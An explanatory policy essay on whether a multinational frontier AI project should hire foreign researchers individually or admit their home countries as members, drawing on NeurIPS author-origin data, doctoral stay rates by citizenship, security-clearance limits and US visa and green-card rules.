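# Hiring foreign AI researchers or admitting their countries: how a joint frontier AI project gains talent

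## What is the choice between hiring researchers and admitting their countries?

In a joint frontier AI project, several governments would together fund and oversee a programme to build the most advanced AI systems. Its main laboratories would be in one host country, which is the United States in most proposals. A member state is a country that joins by agreement and takes on rights and duties in the project. The work depends on a fairly small number of highly skilled people, many of whom are not citizens of the host country, so the project's planners have to work out how to get foreign researchers.

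A joint project could hire foreign researchers one at a time, giving each a job offer, a visa and permission to do sensitive work. In this approach, called individual hiring, the researcher's home state (the country of citizenship) has no part. The project could instead admit the home state as a member and expect it to bring researchers as well as money and equipment. Advocates of joint projects often count talent among the benefits of admitting countries. Membership has this benefit only if it brings added talent, meaning researchers, or access for researchers, that the project would not have gained by hiring. If a British researcher would have taken the job anyway, for example, that researcher does not count as talent added by British membership.

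No joint project of this kind operates yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, describes a plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models, has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Until it opens, the argument about talent has to draw on proposals, current rules and the record of older projects in other fields.

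### What the proposals claim

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", a plan that includes a draft treaty. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, experts included. Intelsat, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, was an international organisation that governments founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system. The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes, which already share intelligence), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would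 contract the development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

MacAskill lists access to other countries' talent among the reasons for the United States to join such a project even though it could proceed alone. He reasons that foreigners might grow nervous about helping to develop AGI if that would leave the United States wholly dominant, and that a share in control would reassure them. He also suggests that some of the best American talent might be reluctant to work for a government project, and that an international one could win them over and make them more willing to accept arduous security. He does not quantify either effect, and he presents the whole plan as a tentative work in progress.

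Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This might reassure researchers who worry about American dominance, though perhaps not much. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes as founding members because they have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four countries because the world's chip supply depends on them. He did not choose any of them for the researchers they would bring.

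Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge comes closer to treating researchers as something a country contributes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, with the computing clusters located in the US. Frontier training needs chips, talent, data and energy, and Belfield matches allies to these needs. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have the chip industry; Canada, France and Scandinavia have energy; the United Kingdom and Canada "can contribute their AI talent". This also gives the allies some leverage, because if Washington shut them out, they could put the same resources, researchers included, into a joint project of their own. Belfield calls that outcome very much second best for the allies and doubts how credible it is, since the East Asian allies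 rely on the United States for their defence.

Belfield makes the talent claim in one sentence and doesn't explain how a government can contribute people who are free to work where they like. Such brevity is common. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals, lists mid-sized countries "as sources of talent and state capacity" without elaborating.

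*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) covers talent in more detail, but for a different project. Its 29 authors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers" to compete with the United States and China. These are countries with good researchers, data and computers that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The authors argue that money and computers are not enough to compete. They cite Meta, which had plenty of computing power and data but appears to have struggled, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. The bridge powers could find that critical mass among their own emigrants. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and a partnership might "call home" a large proportion of them.

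The figure of 87 comes from a count of the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, as of 25 October 2025. It includes anyone who works outside the United States and China or originally comes from outside them. A Canadian who has spent twenty years in California counts, as does an American who works in Paris. Natives of any third country also count, whether or not that country would ever join the project. All 87 have some tie to the rest of the world, but that doesn't mean they would leave their current jobs and move. Citation totals also favour long careers, and a project that trains models needs many people who are not yet on such a list.

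To "call home" researchers, Abecassis and colleagues propose substantial salaries, important questions to work on and collective governance. Offering substantial salaries is ordinary hiring. By joining together, the member states add scale, because no single bridge power could pay for a laboratory worth coming back to. EFAI looks like a small first step towards this. Abecassis and colleagues projected, with a warning about the reliability of such estimates, that a single leading training run would cost about $2.8 billion in 2027, more than twice EFAI's announced starting funds.

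### Why not simply hire?

The simplest reply to these arguments is that people can move. Belfield lists talent alongside chips and energy, but while the host has to deal with the Netherlands to get what a Dutch factory makes, it can bring a Dutch engineer to California just by making an offer the engineer likes.

A rich host can make very good offers and choose exactly the people it wants. Hiring them gives no foreign government a vote, a share of the profits or a claim on the finished system. The host can also end an employment contract far more easily than a treaty organisation can expel a member. If visas are the bottleneck, it can loosen its own visa law without anyone else's consent. The pay is large for an individual but small next to the cost of the computers. The number of people who matter most may also be small, since even the case for pooling talent relies on a list of a hundred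 names.

Those names support the case for hiring at least as well as they support the Blueprint. Any of the 87 who grew up abroad and now work in the United States got there by taking a job or a university place, without a joint project. MacAskill's own plan would give the development work to companies that already recruit this way.

Admitting countries also adds a security risk, because each additional government is another organisation through which a spy could reach the work. Belfield favours including allies but ranks a purely national project above an allied one on security, and concedes that the US government may not want to share access or benefits with anyone.

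For a great many researchers this argument is simply correct. It breaks down where something other than the lack of a good offer keeps a person from the work, and where the host cannot remove the obstacle by itself. How often that happens depends on where the researcher lives and what the rules allow, and foreign researchers fall into four groups on that basis:

- *Full-access residents* live in the host country and may do all of the project's work.
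- *Restricted residents* live in the host country, but its rules bar them from part of the work.
- *Movers* live abroad and would come if the project hired them and the host let them in.
- *Non-movers* live abroad and will not come, or may not.

### Where membership can make a difference

If South Korea became a member state, the project might gain money and a more secure supply of chips, but a South Korean engineer who already had full access at a San Francisco laboratory would keep doing the same job. Membership therefore adds almost no talent among full-access residents, except possibly through retention. If MacAskill is right that foreigners would become uneasy about an all-American project, some of them might resign from one, and membership would then keep people the project would otherwise lose. Nobody can measure that effect in advance.

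The case for hiring alone is strongest for movers. Whether they join the project depends on pay and visas, and the host controls both. An agreement with their home state could include a faster visa, but the host could offer that visa without an agreement.

Restricted residents are different, because the project may already employ them but be unable to use them fully. Belfield writes that secure government sites often require employees to be citizens of the country, or even to have been born there, and to have no close friends or family in an adversarial state that could threaten them as a form of blackmail. A higher salary doesn't help anyone meet these requirements. The host might sometimes waive its rules, but it has them because it knows little about a person's life in another country and has little power over that person after they return there. The home state has records and courts,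 so it can vet its own citizens, vouch for them and promise to prosecute anyone who leaks. A membership agreement could secure these assurances, which a researcher can't provide to an employer, however willing. Belfield is optimistic because the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners, who have managed to reassure it about their own security.

This group could also grow very quickly. AI companies today do not operate like secure government sites. US employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it, so private laboratories give foreign staff access by default. Belfield expects that protection against a determined hostile state would require "wrenching cultural changes" and would probably do severe damage to recruitment, retention and the speed of research. If a government took over a laboratory and imposed such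 rules, foreign employees could go from full to restricted access almost immediately, through no fault of their own. Membership is therefore a more valuable source of talent for a secret project than for an open one. However, it helps only citizens of the country that joins, so British membership would not help an Indian employee at the same laboratory.

Some researchers won't move because they have children at school or elderly parents, or just like where they live. A project can employ many of them through an office in their own country, without a treaty, as long as the project's host country is willing to let the work leave its territory. If the work is too sensitive for an ordinary office, the project needs a protected site abroad, which requires the cooperation of that country's government. Forethought's draft treaty puts half of the project's computing power on the territory of founding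 members other than the United States. A government that can guard a data centre can presumably also guard a laboratory, and a researcher in Tokyo could then do restricted work without emigrating.

Other researchers who won't move object to the project itself. They may not want to strengthen a single foreign power, or a private company that isn't accountable to anyone they elected. Abecassis and colleagues believe that top researchers increasingly reject opaque corporate development and would be strongly motivated to join a responsible project that serves their home countries. They may be right, but they do not estimate how many researchers would turn down a job for this reason. Giving their home countries a share of control could persuade these researchers to join when a higher salary would not.

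The remaining non-movers are researchers whom a government prevents, or could prevent, from joining. MacAskill imagines other countries threatening, among other things, to ban work for US-based AI projects. A job offer can't lift such a ban, but the government that imposed it might lift it in return for membership in the joint project.

People can also change groups, which complicates the optimistic view of movers. A French researcher who accepts an offer and gets a visa stops being a mover when she arrives. If the project is open, she becomes a full-access resident, and hiring has fully succeeded. If the project is secret and France is not a member, the host may admit her to the country but bar her from the project's work.

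## Where do top AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

AI companies rarely publish the nationalities of their staff, so nobody can directly count how many foreign researchers already live in the United States and how many remain abroad. Most studies instead start with the names listed on papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious annual meeting in AI research. An online search can usually establish where each person studied and where they work now.

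### Tracing the authors

The standard version of this method comes from MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses a random sample of 186 of the 2,671 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2022. MacroPolo's staff looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, they recorded the country of each author's first degree, the country of the highest graduate degree (finished or in progress), the current institution, and the country of that institution's headquarters. They had done the same for 675 authors in 2019. The margin of error is seven percentage points for the conference as a whole and somewhat wider for any smaller group, such as foreign graduates of American universities.

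NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, and MacroPolo treats researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top fifth of the field. This group is much larger than the few hundred people who might lead a frontier project. MacroPolo also traced everyone who wrote a paper chosen for oral presentation, a smaller group representing about the top 2%.

The country of a researcher's first degree is used as a proxy for their country of origin. In *Talent in, Talent out*, a study for the European think tank interface, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) justify this by noting that only 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries study abroad. But that figure covers all students, and future AI researchers may well be more likely to study abroad. MacroPolo (2019) called the measure imperfect because it counts Chinese-born researchers who took their first degree in the United States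 as coming from the United States.

These studies also use "work" broadly. They count doctoral students as working at their universities. Counts of people at "American institutions" may include those who never emigrated, such as a British researcher at Google DeepMind in London, who has a British workplace but an American employer.

### From 2019 to 2025

After MacroPolo closed, *The Economist*'s *China is winning the AI talent race* repeated its exercise on a larger scale, tracing almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 papers at the December 2025 conference. The table compares its results with MacroPolo's. Several of the 2019 figures come secondhand from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and several of the 2022 figures come secondhand from *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, an article from ITIF, a technology-policy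 think tank in Washington.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| At American institutions: Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| At American institutions: American first degree | 31% | 37% | about 35% |

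Half of the authors now start out in China. Nine of the ten universities that trained the most authors as undergraduates are Chinese, according to The Economist. Tsinghua University in Beijing accounts for 4% of all authors, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American institution, accounts for 1%. The most selective group, the top 2%, looked more American in 2022 but was changing even faster. ITIF reports that between 2019 and 2022 the American-trained share of this group fell from 35% to 28% while the Chinese-trained share rose from 10% to 26%, and that 57% of the group still worked in the United States.

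The conference data probably overstate China's share of top researchers. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, that China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its companies to publish, and that America's best people increasingly work in secretive laboratories. These factors have less effect on the mix of people within American institutions, because colleagues there face similar incentives. That mix is also the more useful measure for a project with its laboratories in the United States.

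American institutions' share of authors at the conference fell from 59% in 2019 to 32% in 2025, but their number of authorships roughly doubled because the conference grew nearly fourfold. It accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 5,290 in 2025. People with Chinese first degrees at American institutions fell from about 16% of all authors to about 11%, but their number more than doubled. The United States has a larger pool of foreign talent to hire from than it had in 2019, and a much larger pool has grown up in China.

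About 30% of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees outside the United States and China. That 30% includes graduates from Britain, Germany, South Korea and every other likely member state, but also from India, Iran and dozens of other countries. If a joint project in the United States introduced new rules barring foreigners from sensitive work, admitting allies could restore access for only some of them. The largest group of foreign researchers would still be from China, which MacAskill's plan leaves out of the founding members.

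### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Chinese graduates increasingly build their careers at home. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, the share who had stayed there rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025, The Economist found. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* on Archive MacroPolo, a website using the name of a think tank that has closed, describes China's retention rate as still declining. Because the think tank has closed and this claim contradicts both The Economist and Sheehan and Zhuang, it is safer to ignore the site's figures.

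The choice of graduate school seems to largely determine where top AI researchers work. *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) reports that, in the 2022 data, 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who went to graduate school in China stayed in China. By 2025, about three fifths of the Chinese graduates were continuing their studies in China. A project that recruits only fully trained researchers would therefore choose among people whose location depends heavily on a decision they made in their early twenties.

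The 2019 study's sample included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. Matt Sheehan, who worked on that study, followed them up six years later with Sophie Zhuang at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities and three in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, and more than half of those 41 were at giants such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

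This retention is impressive. Over those six years, the US government restricted student visas and prosecuted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed, the pandemic cut flights between the two countries, and China's own AI industry caught up. With a sample of 100, the figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, but even 80 would be a large majority. Some unhappy researchers changed employers without changing countries. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly labelled China a serious security threat. He went to Google.

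The ten who returned to China tended to be unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. A well-known returnee, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. American start-ups now build on the company's Kimi models.

The Economist's finding is less reassuring for the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is compatible with the Carnegie result because the two studies looked at different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group, whether or not its members kept publishing. The Economist counted people with papers at the 2025 conference, including younger people and people who had studied outside the United States. A professor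 in Beijing is more likely to have such a paper than an employee of a closed laboratory in San Francisco. Carnegie's figure is the better guide to whether the host can keep researchers it already has, while The Economist's is the better guide to how recent graduates behave.

### Stay rates by citizenship

Official American statistics avoid the problem of the first degree by using citizenship instead. *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's agency for science statistics, covers foreigners who earned a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university. It reports their stay rate, the share who still lived in the United States in February 2023, about five years after graduating for one group and about ten for an older one.

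| Citizenship | Doctorates, 2017–19 | In the US after about 5 years | Older group (2012–14), after about 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 2,600 | 97% | 96% |
| India | 5,750 | 86% | 75% |
| China (with Hong Kong and Macau) | 15,850 | 83% | 85% |
| Taiwan | 1,150 | 68% | 66% |
| Europe | 4,600 | 63% | 57% |
| Canada | 950 | 59% | 62% |
| South Korea | 2,550 | 50% | 45% |
| All countries | 44,450 | 73% | 68% |

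These numbers cover every science from biology to economics, so they are only a rough guide to AI. Computer scientists and mathematicians of all nationalities stay in America at slightly higher rates than average, 75% after five years and 76% after ten. The graduates who most often go home are citizens of close American allies, while those from Iran and China mostly stay. Allied citizens have good places to return to, and they face few legal or political obstacles to staying in America. A South Korean with an American doctorate who lives in Seoul has very often had the chance of an American career and preferred something else. Some of these people would come back to America for a better offer. Others are non-movers, and if South Korea's membership adds talent, much of it will probably be researchers like them, working at home.

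### India

India's place in AI depends on which group of people a study counts, but its share of the broad workforce is large. Pal and colleagues analysed the public profiles of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals. They estimate that people with Indian first degrees made up 19.0% of those in the United States in September 2025, up from 15.6% a year earlier, while the Chinese-trained share fell from 10.6% to 7.7%. The profiles come from sites that few people in China use, so the study leaves out China's domestic workforce. Bengaluru alone has more than 207,000 AI professionals, over twice as many as any American city.

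Among researchers the order reverses, with China ahead of India. In 2019, Chinese graduates were 27% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions and Indian graduates were 11%. MacroPolo found that India's share of top researchers by origin had declined by 2022. In 2025, all countries besides China and the United States together supplied only about 30% of the authors at American institutions, so India's share must be well below China's 35%. *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 50 leading AI researchers in the United States who came from China and 14 who came from India.

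According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India and China both produce more bachelor's graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, but only China also produces more doctorates. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) describes the usual career of an Indian researcher: an undergraduate degree in India, presumably at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, then graduate study abroad, then a job in the United States or Europe. Suri attributes this to India's lack of a strong research environment, and wants the country to fund four to six research centres with internationally competitive salaries.

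In MacroPolo's 2019 data, as reported by IndiaAI, a government portal, 12% of the world's most elite AI researchers had taken their first degree in India, but none of them worked there. By 2022, about a fifth of Indian researchers in the wider top-20% group had stayed to work in India. A chart in The Economist shows only 28 top researchers in India in 2025, out of about 5,800 worldwide (a wider count than the sample of 600 papers). Among Indian citizens who earned American doctorates in 2024, across all research fields, 88% intended to stay in the United States, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*.

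India is the clearest case for hiring researchers individually. Its top researchers leave for better laboratories and better pay, which a host can offer without consulting the Indian government, and most of them are already abroad. Indian membership could help them only if a secret project would otherwise exclude them from work they now do, but that exclusion would affect many researchers.

### Europe, Canada and the smaller countries

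Europe trains more top researchers than it employs. In 2019, 17% of NeurIPS authors had a first degree from Europe, but only 10% worked there. Europeans made up 11% of the authors at American institutions, the same share as Indians. The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues suggests that middle-sized countries could call researchers home, and these figures give that idea some support. But Pal and colleagues find that Europe is already keeping more of its own graduates. The share of Germany's AI workforce with a German first degree rose from 46% to 49.8% in one year, and Finland's domestic share rose from 50.2% to 59.1%. These shares cover the whole AI workforce, so they provide little direct evidence about elite researchers, and a domestic share can also rise because fewer foreigners arrive.

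The ranking of allies by AI talent depends on the source. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 31,450 AI authors and inventors in Canada and 5,960 in South Korea, using a broad definition that covers research, datasets and new models. But The Economist's chart of top researchers at NeurIPS shows 244 in South Korea, which ranks third in the world, and 140 in Canada.

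Israel has many AI researchers for its size. Pal and colleagues rank it seventh in the world, excluding China, by number of AI researchers and engineers, and The Economist's chart shows 76 top researchers there, nearly three times as many as in India. NCSES does not list Israelis separately, so their stay rate in the United States is unclear.

The evidence on Taiwan is thin. CSET counted nine leading researchers in the United States from Taiwan and ten from the United Kingdom, which has almost three times the population. About two thirds of Taiwanese doctoral graduates stay in the United States, a higher share than of those from Europe or Canada. Planners may have overlooked Taiwan as a source of researchers because of its importance for chips.

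Iran is the extreme case. Its citizens earned slightly more American science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 than South Koreans did, and nearly all of them stayed in the United States. The Economist's chart shows six top researchers working in Iran itself. Most of the Iranian talent that a project in the United States could use is therefore already there. But the project may not be able to let these researchers do sensitive work, and Iran is among the countries least likely to join an American-led project and vouch for them.

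### Inside the laboratories

Conference papers are a poor guide to who builds frontier models, because these researchers often cannot publish their work. Google DeepMind, for example, introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The researchers a joint project most needs, those who know how to train the best models, may not have had a paper at NeurIPS for years. A few staff lists give more direct evidence.

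When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All were immigrants, and seven were natives of China, according to a memo that Metz and Tan describe. A longer list of 44 names soon circulated on social media. NDTV's *List of 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team revealed* reports that half of them were from China and two were of Indian origin, but the list came from an anonymous employee and nobody has confirmed it. Meta assembled the team through ordinary hiring, largely by paying very large sums to researchers at rival companies.

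Graduates of Chinese institutions appear to be less common at OpenAI. The Economist examined 483 people credited as contributors to the company's GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff, which lowers the figure. If a third of them were not researchers and none of that third had a Chinese degree, the share among the researchers would be about 22%, still well below the 35% at American institutions generally. The two companies may recruit differently, or Chinese graduates may be more common in universities and published research than in the closed laboratories. It is hard to tell which, because the data cover only one new team at one company and one model at another.

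Company founders come from a wider range of countries. *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of leading AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. Nine founders came from India, eight from China, three from France, and two each from Britain, Canada and Israel, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). Founders are not necessarily researchers, and the count is based on where they were born, not where they studied, but it fits the pattern of Indians being better represented in companies than at conferences.

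All these lists go out of date quickly. Zeki Data, a British firm whose analysis Nolan describes, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026. Since 2022, the number of people in these roles had grown by an average of about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If those rates held over the last year, roughly half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers, and more than half of Anthropic's, arrived after Meta announced its first 11.

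Security rules often depend on citizenship, which even a complete and current staff list would not show. The university association AAU, citing the US National Science Board, reports that 57% of the computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates who worked in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born, but many of them have presumably become American citizens since they arrived. The NeurIPS data classify researchers by first degree, so they count a Tsinghua graduate who has become American as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen with a first degree from Berkeley as American. Sheehan and Zhuang traced where their 87 researchers work but not their citizenship, so the study doesn't show how many of them a project would have to turn away if it admitted only citizens of its member states.

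## How many researchers can visas and offices abroad bring in?

Foreign researchers who have become American citizens usually spent a decade or more on student visas, on work visas and waiting for permanent residence. The system is slow, but it has room for many people. The Economist's chart shows about 5,800 top AI researchers worldwide, while the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has 85,000 new places a year. A joint project in the United States that wanted a few hundred or even a few thousand foreign researchers would not run out of visas. Delays, rules that change every few months, and anything that discourages young researchers from coming to study would be bigger problems. American law and policy cause much of this, so the United States could reduce these problems without admitting any other country to the project.

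### From student visa to citizenship

A typical foreign researcher enters the United States on an F-1 student visa and spends five or six years on a doctorate. After graduating, she can work for a year through Optional Practical Training (OPT), and graduates in science and technology can add two more years. *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, reports that 67% of foreign students who complete a PhD use OPT. OPT has no lottery or annual limit, so an AI company can employ a new graduate for up to three years before she needs another visa.

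The usual next step is the H-1B, which the employer has to request. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Demand exceeds this, so the government holds a lottery each March, and winners can start work in October. Three years of OPT usually give a graduate three attempts at the lottery.

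Universities and certain non-profit organisations are exempt from the H-1B lottery, according to JD Supra's *USCIS Implements Wage‑Level H‑1B Lottery*. The law also exempts government research organisations, so a joint project's legal form would affect its hiring. A government laboratory could request H-1Bs at any time of year and in any number, but a company that developed AI under contract, as in MacAskill's plan, would have to enter its recruits in the lottery.

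Leading researchers can use a faster option, the O-1A, a visa for people with "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science and business. An applicant who has not won a major international prize normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include original contributions, scholarly articles, judging other people's work and high pay. There is no annual limit on the number of visas. Each lasts up to three years, and the holder can renew it indefinitely, usually for a year at a time. For an extra fee, the government promises to act on the petition within 15 business days. Someone with several papers at leading conferences, experience as a reviewer and a salary from a frontier laboratory has a good chance of qualifying, but a researcher whose best work is secret may find it harder to prove extraordinary ability.

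The H-1B and O-1A are both temporary. For permanent residence, known as a green card, AI researchers mostly use one of two categories:

- *EB-1* is for people of extraordinary ability and for outstanding professors and researchers.
- *EB-2* is for people with advanced degrees. The employer normally has to show that no qualified American is available, but a national interest waiver lets applicants skip this test and apply without an employer.

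For people born in most countries, the whole green card application takes roughly one to two years. After five years with a green card, or three for those married to an American, the holder can apply for citizenship, which takes several more months. A British researcher who applied under EB-1 straight after her doctorate could therefore become an American citizen about seven years later.

### The limit on each country

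Researchers born in India or China wait much longer, because people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of a year's green cards. An engineer born in Hyderabad who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Indian queue, unless her spouse was born in a country with a shorter one.

The 7% limit per country leaves few places for Indian and Chinese workers. The US government issues at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, according to Business Today's *US December 2025 visa bulletin* (2025). EB-1 and EB-2 each get 28.6% of them, or about 40,000, so each country's share is 2,800 per category. Spouses and children take roughly half, which leaves places for about 1,400 Indian workers and 1,400 Chinese workers a year in each category. Both countries receive more when others leave places unused. But Chinese citizens alone earned about 5,300 American doctorates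 in science and engineering each year from 2017 to 2019, and most of them stayed.

Each month the State Department publishes cut-off dates, and only people who joined the queue before the relevant date can receive a green card. The table shows the July 2026 dates from UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) and how long before July 2026 each one fell.

| Category | Born in China | Born in India | Born in most other countries |
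|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 1 June 2023 (3 years 1 month) | 15 October 2022 (3 years 8 months) | No queue |
| EB-2, including the national interest waiver | 1 September 2021 (4 years 10 months) | Unavailable | No queue |

"Unavailable" means that the government was issuing no EB-2 green cards to Indians. A month earlier, UT Southwestern's *June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) gave a cut-off of 15 January 2014 for this group, a wait of more than 12 years. The dates can also move backwards. India's EB-1 date moved back by more than five months between June and July, and Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases August 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) describes official warnings that India's EB-1 and China's EB-2 could move back or close later. A new annual supply of green cards becomes available each October, which normally reopens closed categories.

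These figures are for people now at the front of the queue, who joined when it was shorter. An Indian researcher who applies for a national interest waiver today may well wait for decades. EB-1 would be much better for her if she qualified, because the wait there is currently between three and four years for both Indians and Chinese.

People in the queue rarely have to leave. Once the government has approved a worker's green card petition, she can keep extending her H-1B beyond six years until her turn comes. This helps explain why 86% of Indian doctoral graduates are still in the country after five years. The main drawback is that they remain foreigners with temporary status. An Indian who applied under EB-2 in early January 2014 and received a green card in June 2026 could not normally become a citizen until 2031, seventeen years after joining the queue. This delay would be a much bigger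 problem for a secret project that needed staff with American citizenship than for an open one.

Admitting close allies would not shorten the queue, because people born in Britain, Germany, Japan or South Korea don't face one in either category. Congress could exempt Indian and Chinese researchers from the limit with or without a treaty.

However, agreements between governments have sometimes made temporary visas easier to get. Canadian professionals can work in the United States under the North American trade agreement, with no lottery or annual limit. In 2005, soon after the United States and Australia signed a free trade agreement, Congress created a visa just for Australians, with 10,500 places a year. Chile and Singapore have reserved shares of the H-1B. Congress could have offered all this to everyone, but it chose to favour partners. South Korea has sought its own quota for years without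 success, and membership of a joint project might strengthen its case. A quota would probably add few top researchers, because many of them could get an O-1A anyway.

### Fees, lotteries and court rulings

In September 2025 the White House (2025) issued a proclamation barring new H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their employers paid $100,000. According to WashU, a university in St. Louis that sponsors these visas, foreign students who switched to an H-1B inside the country were exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, so a government that supported a joint project could have exempted it from the fee.

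Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 H-1B fee. Mekelburg reported in *Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge* (2025) that a federal judge had rejected a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber appealed a few days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in a separate case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a California judge also struck down the policies that put the fee into effect.

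On 24 July, an appeals court in Boston refused the government's request to suspend Sorokin's ruling, Raymond reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). President Trump extended the fee for another year in September 2026, but WashU says the government still cannot collect it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that the conflicting decisions could bring the question before the Supreme Court.

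The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is also trying to introduce similar charges through ordinary regulation. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. This apparently includes petitions for foreign graduates already in the country, which the 2025 charge did not cover. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. For a science graduate who used all three years, the university would pay $100,000.

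A frontier laboratory can easily afford such sums for a researcher it really wants, but under the OPT proposal universities would pay for graduates who were leaving to work for somebody else. The Institute for Progress, which favours more skilled immigration, estimates that the fee would cut participation in OPT by between 23% and 99%, a range too wide to show much beyond the direction of the effect. In the institute's survey of current and recent foreign students, the fees made them 40–80% less likely to try to stay, but people often overstate in surveys how strongly they would react to a price.

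The new lottery rules, by contrast, should help AI companies. Since 27 February 2026, an applicant's chance has depended on how their salary compares with local pay for the same occupation. Applicants at the highest of four wage levels get four entries and those at the lowest get one, according to Particle's *Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection Set for FY 2027*. When DHS proposed the change, it projected that applicants at the top level would have about a 61% chance of selection, against 15% at the bottom. Frontier laboratories pay enough to put nearly all their researchers at the top level. At that rate, a graduate with three attempts would have about a 94% chance of winning at least once.

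Foreign students also cannot be sure how long they will be allowed to stay. In July 2026 DHS finalised a rule that would generally admit them for four years at a time, although most doctorates take longer. A federal judge temporarily blocked the rule in September, and students can still stay for as long as their courses last, according to the American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026).

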